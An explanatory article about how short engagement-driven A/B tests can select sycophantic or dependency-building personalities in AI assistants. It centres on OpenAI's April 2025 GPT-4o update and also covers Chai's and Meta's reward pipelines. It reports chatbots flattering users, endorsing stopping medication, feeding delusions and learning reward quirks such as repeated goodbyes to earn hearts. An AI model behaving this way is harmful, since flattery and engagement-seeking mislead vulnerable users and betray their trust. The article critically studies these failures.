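# Why short engagement experiments can ship harmful personality changes in AI assistants

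## How does an A/B test decide which personality an assistant gets?

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares the results. Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT use these tests to choose between versions of a model. Some versions differ in ability, while others differ mainly in manner, such as being chattier, warmer, or quicker to agree. If users given the new version rate its replies higher and come back more often over a week or two, the company has a reason to give that version to everybody.

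An A/B test that runs for a week or two is long enough to measure whether people like an assistant, but it may be too short to measure how the assistant affects them. Someone who confides in a flattering chatbot every night may, over months, come to depend on it or grow more certain of a false belief. An experiment that ended in the second week would miss these changes.

### Personality changes, sycophancy and delayed harm

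A personality change is an update that alters an assistant's tone, warmth, agreeableness or conversational habits. Engineers make one by training the model further or by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. If a user writes that the first draft of a novel is finally done, one version might answer, "Congratulations. Would you like help revising it?" Another might answer, "You did it! How are you going to celebrate?" Both replies are acceptable, and users differ on which they prefer. In its April 2025 notice *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default personality could suit all of its 500 million weekly users.

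Warmth becomes sycophancy when the assistant agrees with, flatters or validates the user without good reason. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets the boundary at the point where affirming the user compromises independent judgment. Politeness, empathy and honest agreement are not sycophantic on their own, and a reply can be sycophantic without containing a factual error.

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that consistently judges cleaning up after pets to be good, but calls it bad when told only that the user does not prefer this choice. The user offered no argument, so the stated preference alone explains the switch.

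A model can flatter without any such reversal. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that praise and agreement can each occur without the other. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants an opinion on a haiku about fast food in a hotel room. The poem doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. A reply that only praises the vivid details fails OpenAI's standard. The approved reply also praises them, but it mentions the syllables and suggests adding a sensory detail.

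Sycophancy is more common on some subjects than others. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations where people sought personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to an extract that the blogger Simon Willison posted in May 2026. Users have few outside facts to check a reply against on those two topics.

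Delayed harm is damage to a user that appears only after the test window or only with repeated use. In another exchange in the Model Spec, a user mentions feeling a little lonely tonight. OpenAI wants a reply that expresses sympathy, offers to talk and asks what would help. It rules out a reply in which the assistant wishes it could hold the user and calls the user special. The second reply may do no damage on a single evening, and a lonely person might well rate it higher. But someone who receives it every evening for months may gradually see less of other people. Sycophancy overlaps with delayed harm but is not the same thing, because it can also hurt a user immediately, for instance when an assistant applauds a decision to stop taking a medicine.

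### What the test measures

Companies randomise because comparisons without randomisation can mislead. Users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) explain in *Introduction and Motivation* that heavy users both run into more errors and cancel less, so the correlation doesn't show that crashes keep people subscribed. Likewise, if people who have warm conversations with an assistant return more often, the warmth may not be the reason, since users who are already keen may draw warmer replies.

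In an A/B test, a random procedure sends each user either to the existing version (the control) or to the new one (the treatment), and the user keeps that version on every visit. Both versions run over the same days. With enough users, the two groups will be alike on average in age, loneliness, enthusiasm and everything else, so a difference in behaviour too large for chance must come from the version. For any metric X, Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, define the treatment effect as the difference between the two group means:

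$$\tau = \bar{X}_B - \bar{X}_A$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people get each version for a week. The control group is active on 3.20 days on average and the treatment group on 3.23, and individuals vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 2.2 days. The estimated effect is 0.03 days. A different random split would have given a slightly different number, and a confidence interval expresses how much such estimates vary. The usual 95% interval is

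$$(\bar{X}_B - \bar{X}_A) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

where s is the standard deviation and n the number of users in each group. Here it runs from about 0.01 to 0.05 days. Intervals built this way contain the true effect in about 95 experiments out of 100. Since this one excludes zero, the company would call the gain statistically significant. With only 10,000 users in each group, the interval would run from −0.03 to 0.09, and nobody could tell whether the new version had raised activity or lowered it.

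Experimenters commonly plan for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a chosen size. The number of users this takes varies by metric. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a two-week test on 100,000 users that could detect a 1% change in one metric but only a change of at least 3% in another. They advise running every test for at least one full week, to capture the weekly cycle, and then for several more. But for sessions per user, a standard measure of return visits, a longer test is no more likely than a short one to detect a change of a given size.

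A large service can compute hundreds of metrics from one experiment, and a new version will often improve some and worsen others. Experimenters therefore choose in advance a single metric for judging success, called the overall evaluation criterion (OEC). Kohavi, Tang and Xu give active days per user as an example. The OEC must be measurable within the experiment, ideally in one or two weeks, and the company must believe that raising it advances its long-term goals.

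Few metrics can both be measured in a short experiment and predict a change's long-term effect. Profit does not, because a price rise lifts it now but may drive customers away later. A search engine's market share is also misleading in the short term, since worse results force people to issue more queries. Message counts have the same weakness for an assistant, because a vague answer can provoke more follow-up questions than a clear one. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, by Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, calls the choice of an overall evaluation criterion (OEC) a key challenge because a short-term movement in a metric may not predict the long-term effect of the change.

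Companies can also set guardrail metrics, which must not worsen beyond a set limit even if the main metric improves. When Microsoft tested extra links in the advertisements on its search engine Bing, it wanted more revenue per user without a fall in user engagement. Engagement was the guardrail that protected users in that test, so a test meant to raise engagement needs a different one.

### From training to launch

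OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a new version of ChatGPT reached users at that time. The company wrote it after withdrawing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

Engineers start with a base model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to behave as an assistant. They first train it on ideal answers written by people or existing systems. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe, in line with OpenAI's Model Spec, and liked by users. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one candidate, which can have a personality that no single adjustment would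 have produced.

OpenAI then tests the candidate internally. Offline evaluations run it on fixed sets of prompts, with no live users, to assess its mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Expert testers also talk with it at length, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch, though in spring 2025 the ones that could do so dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested how its models answered people who asked about suicide or health.

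A candidate that still looks promising goes to an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons where people choose between replies, and usage patterns, which can mean days active, messages sent or return visits. These are all engagement metrics, measures of use or approval. A rating records one person's opinion of one reply, and only from users who choose to give one. Usage data cover the whole test period, but they don't record whether the user slept, quarrelled with a spouse or stopped seeing friends.

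OpenAI uses thumbs ratings both to train its models and to judge them. If a candidate model has learned to please users, the A/B test then measures how pleased they are, so it is a weak check on that error.

Meta's published practice relies more on usage. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes A/B testing every model update, with results read after one week and success judged mainly by the breadth and depth of engagement. Li, Nath and colleagues, also at Meta, call randomised experiments the "decision standard" for engagement in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026). They use these experiments to compare system prompts and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Each readout takes seven days and test slots are scarce, so the team built a tool to rank candidates beforehand. The tool is built around a classifier that predicts whether a user will return within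 six hours.

The results suggest that a week is enough to detect fairly small differences in engagement. In the latest batch of eight experiments, 33 of the 78 comparisons between versions in the same capability tier showed a statistically significant change after seven days.

People make the final decision, and they can go against the test result. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms treat experimental estimates as one of several inputs, alongside drawbacks and benefits that aggregate metrics miss. A good result still strongly influences the decision. OpenAI launched its April 2025 update on the basis of one, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

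### Seven days of data and a six-month outcome

Sigerson and colleagues based their account of industry practice on a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Experiments typically last from three days to three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organisations found that most ran for two weeks or less. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and Booking.com runs more than 25,000. These totals cover all kinds of product changes, so they show how routine short tests have become but give little indication of how many concern a chatbot's personality.

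At least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more, but long tests are especially burdensome for an assistant's personality. A company can run thousands of tests at once by placing each user in many of them. Li and colleagues note that this works only when the changes affect independent parts of the product, and a personality is present in every conversation. Over six months, a company could use the same share of users for 26 week-long comparisons in succession or for a single long one. By the time the long one ended, the company might well have replaced both versions.

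But companies track their business results by the quarter or the year, and a version that wins extra visits this week is worth little if subscribers leave in the autumn. The workshop participants all agreed that platforms prioritise long-term outcomes but cannot feasibly run ordinary experiments long enough to observe them. Experimenters therefore use early measurements as surrogates, or stand-ins, for later outcomes, and some platforms keep a holdout group of users on the old version for months as a check. Sigerson and colleagues' standard problem is predicting daily active users at six months from seven days of engagement data. They suggest that chatbots may present a similar problem when a company adjusts the model or the system prompt.

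That prediction has to cross a gap in time. Predicting how users themselves will be doing at six months means crossing a second gap, from what people do inside the product to how they fare outside it. Let S be the engagement metric after seven days and Y a measure of the user's state after 180 days, such as mental health, with higher scores meaning better health. The A/B test estimates the first of these effects, while the harm or benefit to users lies in the second:

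$$\tau_{7} = \bar{S}_B - \bar{S}_A \qquad\qquad \tau_{180} = \bar{Y}_B - \bar{Y}_A$$

Early engagement may be a poor guide to long-term benefit for several reasons. People may like and return to a version that does them no good. An effect from the first week may shrink or change sign. A permanent change also keeps affecting users after the experiment stops. Sigerson and colleagues point out that this violates the classical assumption behind surrogates, that the early measurements capture everything through which the change affects the outcome. For example, the two-hundredth conversation may affect a user in a way that the first ten did not. The company also keeps updating the assistant, so the version users have in month six may not be the one it tested.

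Short experiments also over-represent very active users and miss anyone who does not open the product during the test. A user who is well during the test may be in crisis four months later, when the same assistant is still available. And because τ₁₈₀ is an average, it can be near zero even if a small group is seriously harmed.

Let δ be the largest worsening a company would accept. What must be true of a personality change, and of the people who receive it, for a positive τ₇ to guarantee that τ₁₈₀ is at least −δ, both across all users and among those most at risk?

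## What happened when OpenAI shipped the April 2025 update to GPT-4o?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had done well in an A/B test, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users too heavily. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, so people got the new version without choosing it.

OpenAI confirmed the training change, the favourable test and the dates in two public notices. Most of what is known about the discussions inside the company comes from a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

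### Training on what users preferred

OpenAI was training GPT-4o on users' preferences before it became the default model in May 2024. Millions of times a day, OpenAI showed a ChatGPT user two replies to the same question and asked which was better. It then trained the model to produce the kind of reply people chose. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization", according to a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

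Early versions trained heavily on user preferences did little better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two models and vote for one, it did far better than the company had expected. Some employees warned that relying too much on user preferences could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

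One person who worked on the model told the Journal that the approach produced a "wow" bump in daily active users. The evidence came from internal dashboards, which can't separate the effect of preference training from that of GPT-4o's other new features, such as image and audio handling. Still, the increase helps explain why the method was popular inside the company.

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when OpenAI began tracking usage closely in early 2023, some colleagues objected because they didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

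### The new reward signal

The April update combined several changes intended to help the model make better use of user feedback, remember more about each user and draw on fresher data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already had a primary reward signal that held sycophancy in check, and it believes that the combined changes weakened that signal's influence. This can happen even if the primary signal itself stays exactly the same. In a simplified example, training combines a score P from the primary signal with a score U from users' ratings, and w is the weight given to the ratings:

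$$R = (1-w)P + wU$$

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank reply gets P = 0.8 and U = 0.5, while a flattering one gets P = 0.6 and U = 0.9. If w, the weight on user ratings, is 0.1, the frank reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63, and training makes frankness more likely. If w is 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The order flips when w exceeds one third. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's real mixture has more than two signals, but they show how a modest change in weighting can change which reply the model learns to give.

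OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. When Turley's teams met after the launch to find the cause, they similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to the conversations that users liked.

### HH wins the test

Engineers built many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the responses of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI confirmed in its notices that test users seemed to like the update, but it didn't give the size of the gain, the number of users or the length of the test.

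Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH a "vibe check". A team member said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language.

Accounts differ on how clearly anyone identified the problem before launch. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but it never came up in the formal review.

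OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because some experienced testers disliked it. The testers had no numerical evidence to weigh against the A/B result. Under OpenAI's guidelines, its models were already supposed to avoid sycophancy, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic, by comparison, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

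OpenAI launched HH because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

### From launch to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. The company otherwise did little to announce it because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

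Complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people who had ever lived. ChatGPT said they might be closer to that than they realised, according to a later Wall Street Journal report that the Greek newspaper To Vima carried as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*.

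Some posts were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes ChatGPT endorsing a user's decision to stop taking medication. Another user reported that after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT began insisting that they were a divine messenger. These are users' own reports, and some people were deliberately baiting the model, so the posts are a poor guide to how often it gave such answers. But they suggest that the flattery extended to subjects where it could be dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

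Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Altman posted on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users should get it later that day, Fortune reported.

### Why test users and the public disagreed

OpenAI later wrote that its A/B tests, which included ratings, comparisons and usage data, "didn't have the right signals" to show in enough detail how sycophantic the model was. A user who gets an accurate answer and one who gets an undeserved compliment may both press thumbs-up and return the next day, so both would look satisfied in the company's data.

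People in the test liked HH and many others mocked it within two days, but the two groups were giving different kinds of evidence. Test participants rated single replies, usually to ordinary questions, and had no reason to suspect that strangers were getting the same extravagant praise. People on social media compared screenshots, invented absurd questions and shared the worst answers. A user may enjoy a compliment that seems sincere, then feel differently on learning that ChatGPT praises everyone the same way.

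An average can also hide strong dislike. If 95% of users become active on 0.04 more days a week, and the other 5% are so annoyed that they become active on 0.10 fewer, the average still rises by about 0.03 days. The people who complained on X were OpenAI's most vocal users, and most of the others may still have preferred HH when the company removed it. The backlash therefore doesn't show that the A/B test measured users' preferences wrongly.

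HH's flattery was obvious within a weekend, and OpenAI could have found it on the first day of the test by checking a sample of the conversations for sycophancy. If the test had run for six months with the same metrics, HH might still have kept its lead, so the backlash doesn't show that the test was too short.

In its first explanation, in April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its second, published on 2 May, put more emphasis on the mixture of reward signals and the missing evaluations. The two explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. A company can add a missing sycophancy evaluation before launch, but it has to observe people over a longer period to learn how months of conversation affect them.

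### The rollback restored another sycophantic version

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version it had released in late March that was also sycophantic. During the rollback, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify GG as one of them. The report in To Vima also found that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the version's improvements over earlier ones in mathematics, science and coding.

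HH was available for less than a week, but GPT-4o remained the default model until August, when OpenAI released GPT-5. For most of that spring and summer, people who used ChatGPT for hours every day were using GG or a later version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed a personality users found ridiculous and restored a milder one they were more willing to tolerate. If a personality does its damage slowly, the milder version may be more dangerous because people keep talking to it.

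The Times reporters identified almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine others ended up in hospital. ChatGPT told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension, and an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality. For some users the effects lasted weeks or months. The reporters say this behaviour continued throughout the spring and summer, so HH cannot account for most of it.

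GG cannot explain all of it either. In March, Altman and other executives received many strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Some of those conversations may have happened before GG's release late that month. Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April, had started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March.

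The count of nearly 50 also doesn't show how many crises any version of GPT-4o caused. The reporters looked for people who had been harmed, and had no comparison group of similar people who used a less sycophantic chatbot or none at all. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and some would have become delusional or suicidal anyway. But the reporters could only count the cases they found, so the true number of crises is probably much higher. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused them either.

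In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Because nobody was counting those signs, OpenAI was badly placed to notice if they were more common among users of one version.

GG is therefore a better example of delayed harm than HH, although the evidence is weaker. People noticed HH's excesses immediately, whereas the harm reported with GG developed over long periods of use in a minority of users. Thumbs ratings would not reveal that harm, and neither would return visits, because a delusional user may come back every day.

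### What OpenAI promised

In its May notice, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some models before release, and include sycophancy evaluations in its review. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

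If the first of these promises had been in force in April, the testers' unease could have stopped HH. It would be less useful against a personality that seems pleasant during a few hours of testing but harms people after months. OpenAI also promised to improve its A/B tests, but didn't explain in the notice what they would measure or how long they would last.

In its April notice, OpenAI had committed to giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would be better than counting the thumbs-up after a single reply, but it could still miss harm, because a user who depends on a chatbot, or believes it has revealed a cosmic mission, may be very satisfied with it.

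In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. OpenAI wrote that it cared less about how long people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they accomplished what they came to do, and that spending less time there was often a sign of success. It still tracked whether people returned each day, week or month as evidence that the product was useful, although HH had also done well on daily returns.

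GPT-5, released the same month, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of chatbot interfaces published in 2026, confirmed that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the ChatGPT interface. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn of conversation.

The Model Behavior team had warned about HH. OpenAI later merged this team of about 14 researchers into the larger group that carries out post-training, according to Nerdschalk. The merger could bring their judgment into training earlier, but it could also make them less independent when they review the result.

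### Pressure to grow

Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. He wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

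A company can reach such a goal by attracting new users or by getting existing ones to return more often, and an assistant's personality can affect both. The goal gave OpenAI's employees a reason to favour whichever version brought people back, though it doesn't show that the company weakened its safeguards.

Altman went further in December and declared a "code red", telling staff to put other projects aside and concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Google had just released a strong competitor, Gemini 3. In his memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and gave the top position on LM Arena as an example of what OpenAI should achieve. Signals of this kind had helped make GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic. The Journal reported that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it. In the memo, he also asked for more personalisation,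 which lets ChatGPT refer to earlier conversations and mirror a user's tone.

OpenAI responded that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback could not become too powerful. A spokeswoman said the company balanced feedback against expert review and extensive testing, which allowed it to make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. According to *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Bloomberg that the company had previously declared code reds to focus employees on one task.

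Unwelcome habits still reached the public in a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, which often ended its answers with teasers, such as an offer to reveal three more things. A *TechRadar* writer thought these were designed to prolong the conversation. *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity* describes how OpenAI reduced them in an update after the model's release. The teasers may have led people to send more messages, but that alone wouldn't show that they had been selected through an A/B test.

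OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. It publicly cited declining use, with only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still choosing the model each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had also said in internal meetings that they had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain.

### The lawsuits

By December 2026 a San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most accuse the company of negligence, wrongful death or selling a defective product. Florida and eight other states have also sued. The eight states allege that OpenAI used sycophancy to increase engagement and build dependency, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not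 a product, which would protect it from the stricter rules of product liability. It also says nobody yet knows how much AI contributes to these crises, or whether the people affected would have become ill anyway.

Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission, in its account of the April update, that GPT-4o's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote those words about HH, so they are weaker evidence about conversations with other versions.

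More direct evidence may come from a June 2026 subpoena of OpenAI. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general demanded the company's records on both sycophancy and user retention.

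## How do repeated week-long tests shape a chatbot?

A company can use a single A/B test to choose between a few versions of a chatbot. If each winner becomes the baseline for the next test, a long series of tests steers the chatbot towards whatever the metric rewards, which can include traits that nobody at the company meant to encourage. Chai Research, Meta and Slingshot AI have each described such a process in detail.

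### Chai's reward model

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company used its users' behaviour to make these chatbots more engaging. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to score replies by predicting whether the user would keep talking. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each message, usually four, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one.

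Chai first put each new reward model through an A/B test of about twelve hours, which measured average conversation length. If the model beat the previous best, Chai ran a second test on groups of at least 10,000 new users and counted how many were still returning over the next thirty days. Conversation length rose by as much as 70%, and retention by just over 30%.

These two gains came from different versions. In one thirty-day experiment, a reward model trained to predict whether the conversation would continue made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention by 12.1%. Another reward model, trained to predict whether the user would accept a reply without asking for a new one, made conversations 3.6% longer and raised retention by 24.7%. Training on both kinds of behaviour produced the 30% gain in retention and made conversations 16.8% longer. If Chai had chosen among the three by conversation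 length alone, it would have picked the first, which raised retention the least.

About one in a thousand conversations on the app ran to more than 5,000 messages. These made the average unstable, so Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This was a reasonable statistical choice, but it removed the people with the most exposure to the chatbot from the main short-term metric. The researchers also tracked star ratings and requests for a new reply, but nothing about how users were doing outside the app.

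### Training on heart emojis

Training a chatbot to score well on a metric can make the metric's quirks part of its personality. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, to get more "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. Users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand. The researchers also trained every version for helpfulness and safety, and varied only the weight on hearts.

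In a live A/B test, the version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline. Tripling the weight raised the gain to 28%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The helpfulness score fell by 4% in the milder version and 16% in the stronger one.

The stronger version also kept saying goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a chat, so the model learned that farewells earn hearts. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.7% for the baseline, and in some conversations it appeared turn after turn. A metric that counted messages would have discouraged this habit. The goodbyes were absurd enough for Han and colleagues to recognise them as a fault, but extra warmth towards people seeking companionship is harder to recognise as one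 because it looks like the improvement the company wanted.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

*CharacterFlywheel* describes a longer process that Meta used for the AI characters people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 versions of the underlying model between January 2024 and April 2025. It built V1 to V7 before the public launch in July 2024 and released V8 to V15 afterwards.

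After the launch, each round began with users' conversations with the current version, which Meta filtered for safety and privacy. Trained annotators chose the more engaging reply from each pair, and Meta used their choices to train preference models, which score how engaging a reply is. It also trained user-signal models to predict what users would do next, such as continue the chat within ten minutes or leave a thumbs-up. The scores helped Meta select good replies as training examples, and the preference model then supplied the main reward in reinforcement learning. A new version that passed the offline checks went to a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on it and 10% on the current version.

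Meta judged each test by engagement breadth and engagement depth. Let a be 1 if user i engaged on day d and 0 otherwise, let m be a total for the week such as the number of messages the user sent, and let n be the number of users in the group. Then

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} a_{i,d}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_{i} m_i}{\text{number of users with } m_i > 0}$$

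Breadth is the average share of days on which people used the characters, and depth is the average amount of use among those who used them. For each metric, Meta reported the lift, the percentage by which the new version's figure exceeded the current version's.

Depth can mislead because it leaves out anyone who stays away. Suppose 50 light users send 4 messages each and 50 heavy users send 20 each, so depth is 12 messages per user. If a new version drives away 20 of the light users, depth rises to 14 even though nobody sends more messages. Breadth would fall, so it makes sense to report both.

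Meta counts seven of its eight launched models as improvements on both metrics, though the detailed results show that V8's breadth fell by 0.38%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. V14 had the largest lift in breadth, 8.8%, and V13 the largest in depth, 19.4%. If each version was the control for the next and every one-week gain lasted, the eight lifts compound to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth. Meta's chart also shows engagement growing strongly over the period, though the company notes that model updates don't account for all of it.

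### The V12 failure

V12 was the exception. Its depth fell by 2.9% and its breadth barely moved, although one of Meta's reward models had rated it very highly. Before each launch, Meta measured how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's for the same prompt. V12 won 70.7% of these comparisons on conversations from the public, but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers.

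Meta concluded that training had pushed the model too far towards high scores. A reward model learns from a limited sample of human judgments, so its scores become unreliable for replies unlike those it was trained on. The company decided to keep later win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. This is only a rule of thumb based on a few versions. V14 reached 68.1% on public conversations and still had the largest lift in breadth.

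Meta recognised the V12 problem because engagement fell. If a version raised engagement by flattering people and its win rate stayed below 65%, neither check would give the company a reason to stop it.

Meta found that a user-signal model trained on thumbs-up ratings had learned to score flattery highly, because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when compliments and good wishes are common. *CharacterFlywheel* compares this to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Meta decided to use its user-signal models only to help rank possible training examples, not as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. That reduced one source of pressure towards flattery, but Meta still judged each version's success by engagement.

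### What Meta tracked

Meta also had another language model judge the characters' style. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% in V1 to 63.0% in V8. About half of this rise came before the public launch and the rest with V8. The share with a preachy tone fell from 26.9% in V3 to 18.6% in V6. Less preaching may well be an improvement, and a cheerful reply isn't necessarily sycophantic. Meta gives no sentiment figures after V8, so it's unclear whether the later A/B tests made the characters even more cheerful.

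Meta's full table of results covers engagement, win rates, mistaken refusals, reply length, emojis, tone, obedience to a character's instructions, language matching, and mathematics and coding tests. Its only user outcomes are the two engagement metrics. It has no measures of loneliness, dependence, mental health or time spent with other people, even though Meta describes the product as centred on entertainment, social connections and well-being. It also has no measure of sycophancy.

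Meta had a substantial safety process. Automatic classifiers checked characters when users created or changed them, screened live conversations, and filtered the data used for training. The system rejected any new character that failed a required rule, and people reviewed uncertain or reported characters. A new model reached the public only after passing automated safety tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. These checks can stop a dangerous character or reply, but they are less suited to catching harm that builds up over hundreds of conversations in which each reply is acceptable.

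### Screening candidates before any user sees them

A company can also apply an engagement metric before the A/B test begins. Han and colleagues tested their model of heart reactions for this use against past A/B tests. Across ten earlier versions of Meta AI, the model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts recorded in those tests. Han and colleagues suggested using the score, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release.

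The ranking tool that Li and colleagues described in September 2026 has a broader target. Each candidate writes the next reply in 4,832 stored conversations, and the classifier estimates how likely the user is to return within six hours. The tool averages these estimates, compares the candidate's average with the current version's, and converts the difference into a predicted change in engagement over the test. The conversion also uses three other pieces of information, including whether the candidate belongs to a more capable class of model.

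Li and colleagues compared the tool's predictions with 489 pairs of versions from 27 A/B tests. The strictest check used 113 pairs from eight tests that ran after they had finalized the tool's settings. The tool predicted a clear gain or loss for 75 of these pairs and was right about 58, while the live tests found 68 significant changes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of significant changes it caught, was 81.1%. It never predicted a gain where the test found a significant loss, or the reverse.

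The tool did less well when both versions came from the same class of model, with an F1 score of 66.7%. Personality changes will often fall into this group, because a new system prompt can alter a model's manner without changing its ability.

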